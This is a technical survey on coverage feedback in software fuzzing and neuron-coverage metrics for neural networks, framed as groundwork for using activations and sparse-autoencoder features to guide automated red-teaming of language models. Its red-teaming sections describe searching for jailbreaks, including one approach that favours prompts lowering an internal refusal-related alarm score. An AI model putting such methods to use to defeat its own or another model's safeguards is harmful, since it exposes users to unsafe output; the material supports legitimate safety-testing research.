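# Internal activations and sparse-autoencoder features as coverage signals for red-teaming language models

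## Coverage feedback in software fuzzing and the internal signals of a language model

A fuzzer is a program that tests software by feeding it a very large number of generated inputs and recording which ones make it crash or misbehave. Red-teaming is a similar way of testing a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, by sending it prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers. In both cases there are too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers need a way to choose what to try next. Many widely used fuzzers choose using coverage, a record of which parts of a program each input has exercised. Since 2017, researchers have tried to apply this idea to neural networks, using the network's internal activations in place of the parts of a program.

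### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer starts from a corpus, a stock of sample inputs such as a few small image files for a program that reads images. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) lays out the cycle that follows:

1. The fuzzer picks one input from the corpus, the seed, and decides how many variants of it to make.
2. It mutates the seed by flipping bits, overwriting bytes or splicing in a piece of another seed.
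3. It runs the program on the mutated input while small added pieces of code record the path that the run takes.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer sets the input aside as a potential bug for a person to inspect.
5. If the run reaches code that no earlier run reached, the input joins the corpus and becomes a seed for later rounds. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.

What counts as new code varies from tool to tool. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which many later fuzzers build on, counts edges, meaning jumps from one block of instructions to another. *Technical Details*, a design document that its successor AFL++ inherited, explains that security flaws come more often from an unexpected order of steps than from reaching one more block. For example, runs through blocks A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E touch the same five blocks, but the second contains jumps that the first lacks.

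The same document reports a test on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to files. The starting file reached 163 edges. Mutation without feedback reached 265, mutation with block feedback 1,130, and mutation with edge feedback 2,070. AFL's full scheme, which also records roughly how often a run takes each edge, reached 2,597. The test used one program and one session, and it compared the strategies only on coverage. In a companion experiment that also counted crashes, the full scheme found one crash and the other strategies found none.

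The documentation for *libFuzzer*, the LLVM compiler project's fuzzer, includes a toy program that shows why coverage feedback helps. The program crashes only on inputs that begin with "HI!", and it checks the three characters one at a time. A random three-byte string has a one in 16.8 million chance of matching. With coverage feedback, an input that begins with H reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it until an I follows. The fuzzer therefore has to make three easier guesses instead of one very unlikely one. In the documentation's log, coverage rises at inputs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and the crash comes soon after input 1,832. Coverage is not the only reason for this result, since libFuzzer by default also guides mutations with the values that the program compares.

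### Steering a search and grading a test suite

Coverage steers the search in the loop above, but developers also use it to grade a finished test suite. They run all the tests, measure the share of branches that at least one test reached, and treat a high share as a sign of thorough testing. LLVM also recommends checking a corpus this way after a fuzzer has run for a long time. The two uses need different evidence. Coverage is a good steering signal if a search finds more faults with it than without it, and a good grade if suites with higher coverage catch more faults.

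The evidence on using coverage to grade test suites is mixed, and the dispute is relevant to language models. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, noted that larger suites both cover more code and catch more faults, so the two rise together even if coverage contributes nothing. When they controlled for suite size, the correlation fell to a low-to-moderate level. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the relationship between fault detection, test adequacy criteria, and test set size*, objected that sorting suites into artificial size classes distorts the comparison, and proposed another way to account for size. In *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for comparing fuzzers, rank correlations between line coverage and unique bugs were mostly below 0.60.

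In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with twenty 23-hour runs for each fuzzer and program. Coverage and the number of bugs found had an average rank correlation of about 0.91, probably in part because both totals can only rise during a run. When they ranked the fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found, the agreement between the two rankings was only about 0.50, and the fuzzer with the best coverage often wasn't the one that found the most bugs.

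That evidence against coverage looked weaker after *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently bug counts rank fuzzers. The study split the test programs into random halves and ranked the fuzzers on each half. On FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, the two coverage rankings agreed at 0.84 and the two bug rankings at only 0.37. The coverage ranking from one half predicted the bug ranking on the other at 0.63, better than the bug ranking from the first half did. On Magma, a benchmark with known bugs built in, coverage and bug counts predicted about equally well. Bugs are rare, so bug counts are noisy. Successful attacks on a well-defended language model are also rare, so a tester who checks an internal signal against a handful of them could reject a good signal or accept a useless one by chance.

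### The red-teaming loop and its sparse feedback

Automated red-teaming works much like fuzzing. A prompt writer, which may be a second language model or a program that edits existing prompts, proposes a prompt. The model under test, called the target, answers it. A judge (a keyword rule, a classifier or another language model) decides whether the answer is unsafe, and the writer uses that decision to choose its next prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the target to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and the attack success rate is the share of prompts whose answers the judge labels unsafe.

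If a target refuses 99 prompts in 100, each of the judge's verdicts carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when refusals and unsafe answers are equally common. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) points out that two refused prompts may have had quite different effects inside the model, since one may have left the tendency to refuse unchanged while the other nearly overcame it. The judge gives both the same label, and more queries help little because nearly all of them get that label too. A judge that returns a score instead of a yes or no helps only if refusals differ in score.

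The black-box fuzzers that *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) describes are in the same position, because they cannot detect any change in behaviour short of a crash. On the "HI!" program, such a fuzzer would get no feedback from an input with two correct characters.

### What a transformer exposes on each run

Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because the network runs nearly the same code on every input and the differences between inputs appear in the values it computes. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage for most of the networks they tested. The same input reached less than 10% neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output passes a threshold for at least one input.

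Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector that the next layer takes as its input. Each layer also contains neurons, units that each output one number per token, called the neuron's activation. A model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a common size for small open models, produces about 13 million hidden-state numbers while processing a 100-token prompt.

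A tester with white-box access (to the model's weights and internal values) can read all of this during prefill, the model's single pass over the prompt. Generating the answer takes far more computation because the model writes it one token at a time. White-box access also gives gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change any chosen internal number. Pei and colleagues computed gradients with respect to the input instead of the weights, which they held fixed, whereas training holds the input fixed. A tester can adjust an image along such a gradient, pixel by pixel. Tokens are discrete, so a prompt cannot be adjusted in small steps, but the gradient still shows which positions in it affect the chosen number most. A tester with black-box access sees only prompts and answers.

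### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons are awkward units to count because many respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network meant to undo this mixing. It learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature, and the whole set is called the dictionary.

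Let $z$ be a hidden state of $d$ numbers and let the dictionary hold $m$ features, with $m$ much larger than $d$. The encoder computes a strength for every feature:

$$h(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z\,W_{enc} + b_{enc})$$

Here $W_{enc}$ is a table of learned weights with $d$ rows and $m$ columns, $b_{enc}$ is a list of $m$ learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from those strengths:

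$$\hat z = h(z)\,W_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

Each row of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \lVert z-\hat z\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(z)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is $\alpha$ times the sum of the feature strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

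A toy case with $d=4$ and $m=6$ makes this concrete. Take the hidden state $z=(3.1,\,1,\,2.9,\,1)$ and six features with these directions:

- $f_1=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$
- $f_2=(0.5,\,-0.5,\,0.5,\,-0.5)$
- $f_3=(0.5,\,0.5,\,-0.5,\,-0.5)$
- $f_4=(0.5,\,-0.5,\,-0.5,\,0.5)$
- $f_5=(0,\,-1,\,0,\,0)$
- $f_6=(0,\,0,\,0,\,-1)$

Suppose the encoder uses the same directions, with an offset of −0.1 for every feature, and the decoder has no offset. The products of $z$ with the six directions are 4.0, 2.0, 0.1, 0.1, −1 and −1. After the offset and ReLU, only the first two features are active, at 3.9 and 1.9. The decoder returns $3.9f_1+1.9f_2=(2.9,\,1,\,2.9,\,1)$. The squared error is 0.04, and with $\alpha=0.01$ the penalty is 0.058, for a loss of 0.098. The original vector had four nonzero numbers, each hard to interpret alone. If people have found that $f_1$ responds to text about medicines and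 $f_2$ to French, the two active features give a readable description of the token.

The reconstruction falls slightly short because the offset reduces both strengths by 0.1. A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths. With $K=2$ and no offset, the toy state becomes $4f_1+2f_2=(3,\,1,\,3,\,1)$ and the squared error halves to 0.02.

A list of active features appeals to testers because it resembles a list of executed edges. A prompt exercises a feature if the feature's strength exceeds zero, or some chosen threshold, on at least one token. The resemblance is loose because dictionaries miss concepts and vary between training runs.

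### Undirected and directed signals

AFL's edge count is an undirected signal because it rewards any new program state, dangerous or not. A fuzzer using an undirected signal for a language model would likewise keep any prompt that activated a new neuron, reached an unvisited region of hidden-state space or switched on a new feature. A directed signal rewards movement towards one chosen internal state. Xu and colleagues use a directed signal. They identify neurons whose activations separate harmful from harmless requests, combine them into a single alarm score, and favour prompts that lower it.

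An undirected signal requires no theory of where the faults are, so it could reveal a failure that nobody had thought to look for. But most new internal states are harmless, such as those produced by an unfamiliar recipe or a sentence in Welsh. A directed signal confines the search to where someone expects trouble, which is efficient if the expectation is right but leaves the rest of the model unexplored. It also tends to favour whichever prompt currently scores best. AFL++'s design document reports that older fuzzers that kept and evolved a single best input did no better in its tests than blind mutation, whereas a growing queue of varied inputs did better. Those older fuzzers were maximising coverage, so the result may not fully apply to directed search, but a directed search that keeps only its best prompt could get stuck in a similar way.

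### Four tests for an internal signal

An internal signal can do for prompts what edge coverage does for program inputs if it takes little compute to read on each run, has room to grow instead of saturating, is unaffected by irrelevant variation, and takes new values that correlate with new faults.

Edge coverage is hard to match for speed and memory use. AFL's whole coverage map takes 64 kilobytes, and the fuzzer can examine it in microseconds. In a language model, collecting signals during prefill takes little compute compared with generating and judging an answer. But a sparse autoencoder adds a large matrix multiplication for every token at every layer it reads, and it must be trained first.

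A coverage signal stops guiding the search once every unit has fired. Code coverage of a neural network reaches that point with the first input. Coverage can also level off early in ordinary programs. In experiments by Böhme and colleagues, a fuzzer took only 15 minutes to reach most of the branches it would cover in 23 hours, but it kept finding bugs afterwards. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, repeats a related warning from FuzzBench's developers against starting from a saturated corpus, because fuzzers can barely add to its coverage.

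A coverage signal can also be so sensitive that almost every input counts as new. AFL avoids this by sorting edge counts into coarse buckets, so a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not count as new coverage. According to LLVM's documentation, random behaviour in a program makes similar inputs look different and enlarges the corpus. The problem is much worse for language models, because one extra comma changes almost every number in the hidden states after it. A designer must therefore decide which changes count, by setting a threshold, grouping similar states or using a dictionary of features. Xu and colleagues faced a related problem because the wording around a request also affected the activations, so they compared harmful and harmless requests inside identical wording.

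The link to faults is the hardest to establish, partly because faults are easy to overcount. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) traced 57,142 crashing inputs, all of which AFL's coverage rule had labelled unique, to bugs that nine patches fixed. Counting a hundred rewordings of one jailbreak as separate faults would inflate a red-teaming result in the same way. A fair test of a signal counts distinct faults and either compares the search with and without the signal, using the same resources, or compares test suites of the same size. Results from one target model are also weak evidence. Madadi and colleagues ranked fuzzers by the bugs they found in single FuzzBench programs, and the agreement between the rankings from two programs was only 0.07.

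## Neuron coverage in image classifiers and its weak link to faults

Researchers first applied coverage to neural networks in image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Classifiers are convenient to test because standard datasets supply the correct label for every picture, so a fault is a wrong label. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes the intuition, taken from software testing, that high coverage suggests testers have exercised more of the network's behaviour, so fewer bugs should remain undetected. Most later studies that checked this found little support for it.

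### Counting active neurons

For a set of test inputs $T$, a network with neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$, the neuron coverage that Pei and colleagues introduced is

$$NC(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N : \exists x\in T,\; out(n,x)>t\}|}{|N|}$$

where $out(n,x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$. The numerator counts the neurons that exceed the threshold on at least one input. A made-up network with four neurons and three test images shows how it behaves:

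| Input | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $x_3$ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With $t=0.5$, the first image activates $n_1$ and $n_3$, so coverage is 50%. The second activates only $n_1$, which is already covered, so coverage stays at 50%. The third activates $n_2$ and raises coverage to 75%. A search guided by coverage would not use $x_2$ to generate new inputs, even if a small change to $x_2$ would have produced a wrong label.

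Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. At $t=0.15$ the first two images reach 100%, and at $t=0.75$ all three reach only 25%. The definition does not specify which threshold to use.

A second weakness shows up in the example that Pei and colleagues used to motivate the measure. They imagined a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Few photographs contain a red nose, so ordinary testing might never reveal that the network labels a clown as a car. This fault comes from the combination of the two neurons, but neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. Once an ordinary face has activated the nose neuron and a red car has activated the red neuron, the clown adds nothing to coverage.

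### The DeepGauge criteria

Ma and colleagues proposed a finer set of criteria in 2018 under the name DeepGauge. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, give formulas for them. Several criteria begin by running the training data through the network and recording the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, $low_n$ and $up_n$. K-multisection neuron coverage then cuts that range into $k$ equal sections and asks how many of them the test suite reaches:

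$$KMNC=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{S^n_m : \exists x\in T,\; out(n,x)\in S^n_m\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

Here $S^n_m$ is the $m$-th section for neuron $n$. Other criteria use activations outside the training range or the most active neurons in each layer.

The table below applies all of them to the three images above. It assumes that every neuron ranged from 0 to 0.8 on the training data, that $k$ is 2 for the sections and 1 for the top-k criteria, and that $n_1$ and $n_2$ form one layer and $n_3$ and $n_4$ the next.

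| Criterion | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K-multisection neuron coverage | Sections of the training ranges that at least one input reaches, out of all sections | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Neurons that go above their range plus neurons that go below it, out of twice the number of neurons | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons that go above their range, out of all neurons | 1 of 4 (25%) |
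| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that rank among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one input, out of all neurons | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Top-k neuron patterns | Different combinations of top-k neurons across the layers, as a plain count | 3 |

The same suite scores anywhere from 12.5% to 100% depending on the criterion, so a coverage figure means little without its criterion. K-multisection coverage rises as a suite's activations spread across the range each neuron showed in training, whereas boundary coverage rises only when an input pushes a neuron outside that range.

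Of these measures, only the pattern count would respond to the clown, because it records which combination of neurons was most active. Its problem is the opposite of plain neuron coverage's. A network with ten layers of 100 neurons has $100^{10}$ possible patterns even at $k=1$, so nearly any new image could produce a new one.

### What the DeepXplore experiments established

Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly picked test inputs through each of 15 networks, which handled handwritten digits, photographs, road scenes, PDF files and Android apps. The ten inputs executed every line of code for every network, but neuron coverage, at a threshold of 0.75, ranged from 0.3% for one photograph classifier to 33.1% for one digit classifier.

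Neuron coverage, unlike code coverage, can therefore still grow after ten inputs. But so can many other quantities, including the number of different pixel colours in the test suite, and most of them have nothing to do with errors. The comparison does not show whether activating the remaining neurons would reveal any faults.

Test sets also differ widely in how much coverage they leave to gain. The complete MNIST test set, 10,000 images of handwritten digits, reached between 57.7% and 83.6% coverage on the three digit classifiers, while the complete PDF test set reached 100%. When Pei and colleagues searched for full coverage, they reached it from nine starting images in about seven seconds for each digit classifier, and from 35 images in about 45 seconds for each photograph classifier. These runs left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. Because a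 laptop can fully cover the remaining layers in under a minute, the metric can give little guidance to a longer search.

The percentages in the ten-input experiment are low partly because of how Pei and colleagues scaled the activations. When a network's layers produced values in different ranges, the researchers rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 before applying the 0.75 threshold. Whether a neuron counts as active then depends on the strongest neuron in its layer, and one very active neuron can keep all the others below the threshold.

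Two further experiments came closer to the question of faults. DeepXplore needs no correct labels, because it runs several networks trained for the same job and treats a disagreement between them as a probable error. It starts from an image that all the networks label alike. It then adjusts the image along a gradient to achieve two things at once: make one network disagree with the rest, and activate a neuron that no earlier input has activated. A weight, $\lambda_2$, sets how much the second goal counts. Pei and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 MNIST images with the coverage goal switched on ($\lambda_2=1$) and off ($\lambda_2=0$), and repeated the comparison three times:

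| Run | Disagreements, coverage off | Disagreements, coverage on | Average pixel distance, off | Average pixel distance, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

The coverage goal reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14% in every run and raised neuron coverage by only a little over one percentage point. Pei and colleagues replied that a raw count is a poor measure, since tiny changes to an image that already causes a disagreement can produce many more. They preferred the last two columns, which they interpreted as measuring diversity. Their objection to the count is reasonable, but those columns measure the distance between each generated image and the image it started from. They show that the search moved further from its starting points, but they don't show whether the resulting errors differed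 from one another.

The other experiment added 100 DeepXplore images to the training data of three digit classifiers. After retraining, average accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with 100 random images or 100 adversarial images, which are changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network mislabel them. The experiment tested the DeepXplore method as a whole, so the gain could come entirely from its search for disagreements rather than from its coverage goal.

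### Why test suites must be the same size

The suite-size problem that Inozemtseva and Holmes raised for code coverage applies to classifiers too. If a classifier mislabels one picture in ten at random, a suite of 100 pictures will expose about 10 errors and a suite of 1,000 will expose about 100. The larger suite will usually also cover more neurons, whether or not coverage helps find errors.

Researchers can remove this effect in two ways. They can give many models the same suite, which shows whether models with higher coverage are better, or draw many suites of equal size for one model, which shows whether suites with higher coverage are better.

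### Coverage and robustness across 100 models

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) used the first design in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 classifiers from four architecture families, some on MNIST and some on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They attacked each classifier with three methods for making adversarial images and retrained it separately on the images from each method, which gave 75 more models. They ran every model on its dataset's original test set and recorded eight coverage criteria: plain neuron coverage, the DeepGauge criteria and two versions of surprise adequacy, which measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data.

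They compared these numbers with two measures of robustness, meaning resistance to small changes in the input. The CLEVER score estimates how much an attacker must alter an image before its label can change, so a higher score means a more robust model. The Lipschitz constant limits how far the network's output can move for a given change in the input. The comparison used Kendall's $\tau$, which is +1 if coverage and robustness put every pair of models in the same order, −1 if they never do, and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

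Neuron coverage correlated weakly and negatively with the CLEVER score on both datasets, between −0.16 and −0.29, and showed no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only criterion that correlated positively with either measure was strong neuron activation coverage, which correlated weakly with the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. Most of the criteria correlated with each other, but the two boundary criteria formed a separate pair, which fits their different definition.

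These figures are weaker evidence about test suites than the paper's title might suggest. The suite never changed, so they show that a model is not more robust when a fixed set of images activates more of its neurons. Architecture alone could produce this pattern, because networks differ in width and in how many neurons a typical image activates. The 56 digit models also came from only 14 architectures, so they are far from being 56 independent observations. Dong and colleagues noted that some correlations changed with the dataset and that the GoogLeNet family, whose layers are unusually wide, often showed the opposite pattern to the others.

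Dong and colleagues' second analysis is closer to how a developer would use coverage. For each retrained model, they calculated how much the adversarial images had raised the test set's coverage and how much retraining on images from the same attack had raised robustness. The two gains were not correlated, except for a negative correlation between top-k neuron coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggested that this is because retraining changes the whole network at once, with little guarantee about the result, whereas a programmer can fix a bug and leave the rest of the program alone. A suite could therefore expose real errors and the retrained model could still be no more robust.

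### Coverage-driven search against gradient-based search

Coverage can also guide a search. Of the methods here, DeepHunter (Xie and colleagues, 2019) is the most similar to a software fuzzer. It randomly alters images by changing brightness or contrast, adding noise, shifting, rotating or blurring, and uses coverage to decide which results to keep. In 2020 Yan and colleagues found that it uncovered fewer failures than projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image step by step in whatever direction most increases the network's error. They also added coverage-raising images to the training data and found that the retrained models did not improve as coverage rose.

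Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with an extra dataset of satellite images, a larger network and a second gradient method, FGSM, which requires less computation, for 13 pairings of model and dataset in all. The gradient methods again caused significantly more misclassifications, with a p-value below 0.001 (the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equal). To test whether rotation and blurring, which gradient methods can't use, made DeepHunter less effective, the researchers compared a version limited to pixel changes such as brightness and noise with one limited to changes such as rotation and blurring. They found no significant difference ($p=0.45$).

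This comparison is between an undirected signal and a method that follows the network's error directly. As expected, the second method finds more errors. The comparison also does not isolate coverage, since the two methods differ in almost everything else. Yang and colleagues ran a more telling experiment, which kept DeepHunter's random alterations and changed only the selection rule. One group of models learned from misclassified images that raised coverage, and another from misclassified images that left it unchanged. If coverage identified the more valuable failures, the first group should have been better. None of the differences on 11 measures of model quality was significant (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). The published procedure includes no step to equalise the number of images in the two groups, and a small study can miss a modest effect, but the result gives no reason to prefer images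 that raise coverage.

According to Yang and colleagues, Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term to PGD in 2020 that pushed it towards higher neuron coverage, and this made PGD worse at producing adversarial images. Three years earlier, DeepXplore had also caused fewer errors with a coverage goal than without one. In both cases, the coverage goal diverted part of the search from causing errors to activating new neurons.

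One finding from the replication does favour DeepHunter. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to resist the gradient attacks and then tested them on DeepHunter's images. Accuracy on those images fell significantly ($p=0.024$). DeepHunter found fewer failures than the gradient attacks, but they were evidently of a different kind. The same held when DeepHunter could only change pixels, as gradient methods do. A tester looking for many kinds of error might therefore run both methods. The experiment does not show that coverage was responsible, because random changes without a coverage rule might have found the same failures.

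### Equal-sized suites and the diversity of the inputs

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of coverage as a measure of test suite quality in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They used the second design. For each of six model-dataset pairs, they drew 60 random suites of natural images at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000) and compared suites only with others of the same size.

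They also counted distinct faults instead of wrong labels, much as fuzzing researchers count bugs instead of crashes. They used VGG-16, a separate network trained on a large collection of photographs, to convert each mislabelled picture into a list of visual features. They added the picture's true and predicted labels to the list, then grouped similar pictures into clusters. They treated each cluster as one fault and found between 85 and 187 faults for each pairing of model and dataset.

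They checked this definition by retraining. For each of the ten largest clusters, they added 85% of its pictures to the training data and tested the retrained model on the remaining 15%. A 12-layer network for CIFAR-10 then correctly labelled, on average, 67% of those held-out pictures and 28% of the pictures in other clusters. For a second network, the figures were 69% and 30%. Pictures in a cluster tend to share a cause, but the clusters are not fully distinct, since retraining on one also corrected more than a quarter of the pictures in the others.

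As a rival to coverage, the researchers measured the diversity of the pictures themselves, without running the classifier at all. Their best measure was geometric diversity. If each row of a matrix $V$ holds the VGG-16 features of one picture in the suite $S$, then

$$G(S)=\det(V V^{T})$$

which is the squared volume of the shape that the feature vectors span. For two pictures whose vectors have length 1, it is 0 if the vectors are identical, 0.75 if they lie 60 degrees apart and 1 if they are at right angles. Similar pictures add little volume, and very different ones add a lot.

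The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation with the number of faults over the five suite sizes, for four of the pairings.

| Classifier and data | Geometric diversity | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 to 0.32 | −0.22 to 0.22 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.26 to 0.37 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 0.28 to 0.39 | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.26 to 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.25 |

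Diversity correlated positively with faults in all 20 combinations of classifier and suite size. Neuron coverage correlated significantly with faults in two of the 20, when about one would be expected by chance. The finer criteria gave erratic results. On LeNet-1, strong neuron activation coverage had a correlation of −0.28 with faults for suites of 100 pictures and +0.27 for suites of 200. Both were nominally significant, but the change of sign is consistent with noise across many tests. Surprise coverage, in the version that estimates how likely an input's activations are given the training data, had correlations between −0.06 and 0.32 over the same 20 combinations, most of them too weak to distinguish from zero.

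Diversity correlated with faults better than neuron coverage did, but the correlation was still weak. A rank correlation of 0.3 explains about 9% of the variation in the ranks, so two suites of equal size can differ considerably in diversity and still find the same number of faults. The result may also be partly circular, because VGG-16 features were used to compute both the diversity score and the clusters that counted as faults. A varied set of pictures naturally falls into more clusters of any kind. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test pictures, including the correctly labelled ones, and found that the number of these clusters a suite fell into did not predict its number of faults. That makes circularity less likely, although they ran the check on only two of the pairings.

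The classifiers were rather weak. LeNet-5 labelled 87.85% of MNIST images correctly in this study, compared with 98.93% for the LeNet-5 that Yang and colleagues tested. A model with many errors provides more data for the statistical analysis, but it may fail for cruder reasons than a well-trained one.

Even so, geometric diversity needs no access to the model and, in this study, took much less computing time than the coverage criteria. An internal signal is therefore worth computing only if it finds faults that a simple measure of input variety would miss, and neuron coverage did not meet that standard.

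### Replies in defence of coverage

Defenders of coverage can object that many of these experiments used adversarial images, which are artificial, and that resisting them is a different property from labelling ordinary pictures correctly. This objection carries some weight against the work of Dong and colleagues on robustness, but almost none against the results on equal-sized suites, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues used only natural images. They make the same criticism of the papers that proposed coverage criteria, most of which supported them by showing that coverage rises when a suite contains adversarial images. Such images produce odd activations, so a criterion can respond to them without helping to find errors on natural pictures. Several studies that Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite found a correlation only when adversarial images were present.

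Pei and colleagues offered a different defence, that coverage is valuable because it measures diversity. Besides the pixel distances, they had evidence from LeNet-5, which had 268 neurons in their version. A typical digit activated about 84 of them. Two pictures of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two pictures of different digits shared 46. Activations clearly carry information about what is in a picture, but the coverage of a whole suite may not. Even a suite of a hundred pictures usually contains every digit, so the union of their active neurons differs little from one suite to another. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and diversity in their suites of natural images. Testers who want diversity can measure it directly.

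Neuron coverage can still be defended on the grounds that neurons are the right place to look but these criteria count them too crudely. Dong and colleagues thought this possible, and pointed to earlier work in which a small number of samples was enough to reach high neuron coverage. The criteria count every neuron equally, however little it affects the label. In software, covering new lines helps because inputs that execute the same lines often fail or succeed together. Adversarial images break this pattern in a network. Dong and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2019), who found such images spread throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide up, rather than concentrated in the regions that ordinary tests leave uncovered. If that is right, extending a test suite into new regions does not bring it closer to the errors, and a better criterion would have to divide the space differently,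 for instance by weighting neurons according to their effect on the output.

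## Criteria that weight neurons by layer statistics, importance or cause

Plain neuron coverage records whether each neuron is on or off, independently of the others, and treats all neurons as equally important. From 2020 onwards, researchers proposed replacements that measure how the neurons in a layer vary together, count only the neurons that contribute most to the label, or follow that contribution from layer to layer. Each corrects a real defect, but it is much less clear that they are better at finding faults, because most of the supporting experiments relied on artificial images or on an assumed ranking of the test suites.

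### Neural coverage

According to a survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the usual layer-by-layer criteria still treat neurons as isolated units that are either on or off. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) objected to this in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* because neuron outputs are continuous and neurons in the same layer tend to rise and fall together. Their criterion, neural coverage, measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer spread over the test suite.

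For each layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, neural coverage uses the covariance matrix. The entry $\varsigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$ across the suite, and the diagonal entries are the variances of single neurons. The score adds up the absolute values of all the entries, divides by their number and sums over the layers:

$$NLC=\sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}|\varsigma_{ij}|$$

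DeepXplore's hypothetical clown is a good test case for neural coverage. Suppose a layer has one neuron for noses and one for red, and that a face activates them at (1, 0), a red car at (0, 1) and a blue car at (0, 0). Both variances are then 0.222 and the covariance is −0.111, so the score is (0.222 + 0.222 + 0.111 + 0.111) / 4 = 0.167. Adding the clown, at (1, 1), leaves plain neuron coverage unchanged and lowers neural coverage to 0.125. The variances rise to 0.25, but the covariance becomes zero because noses and red no longer exclude each other, and the score counts any correlation, positive or negative, as extra coverage.

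Yuan and colleagues knew that the score could fall as a suite grows, so they update it only when it increases. A search that followed this rule would discard the clown. Other activation values would give other results, but the example shows that a criterion sensitive to combinations of neurons may not reward new combinations.

For practical reasons, they also wanted a criterion that runs as matrix operations, takes the same small amount of computation to update for every new input, and needs no hand-set threshold. In their experience, calculating coverage took over 80% of the time in tests guided by the earlier criteria, and rewriting the calculations in matrix form made them more than 100 times faster. One version of surprise coverage, which compares each input with every training image, still took over 12 hours to assess one ImageNet suite, while the criteria that need only a small, fixed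 amount of computation per update took minutes.

### The evidence for neural coverage

Yuan and colleagues tested the criterion on image classifiers, image generators and an LSTM, an older kind of language network, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For the LSTM, they compared 17,500 real reviews with two suites made by shuffling the words of the same 100 reviews, one with 17,500 texts and the other with 175,000. They assumed that a good criterion should rank the real reviews highest, the large shuffled suite next and the small shuffled suite last. The table shows how much each suite raised coverage above the level reached by the training data.

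| Criterion | Real reviews | Shuffled, 175,000 texts | Shuffled, 17,500 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural coverage | 1,279.81 | 132.99 | 11.01 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.191% | 2.554% | 1.001% |
| K-multisection coverage, 10 sections | 7.68% | 12.11% | 3.69% |
| Top-k neuron patterns, $k=1$ | 20,252 | 101,789 | 12,118 |

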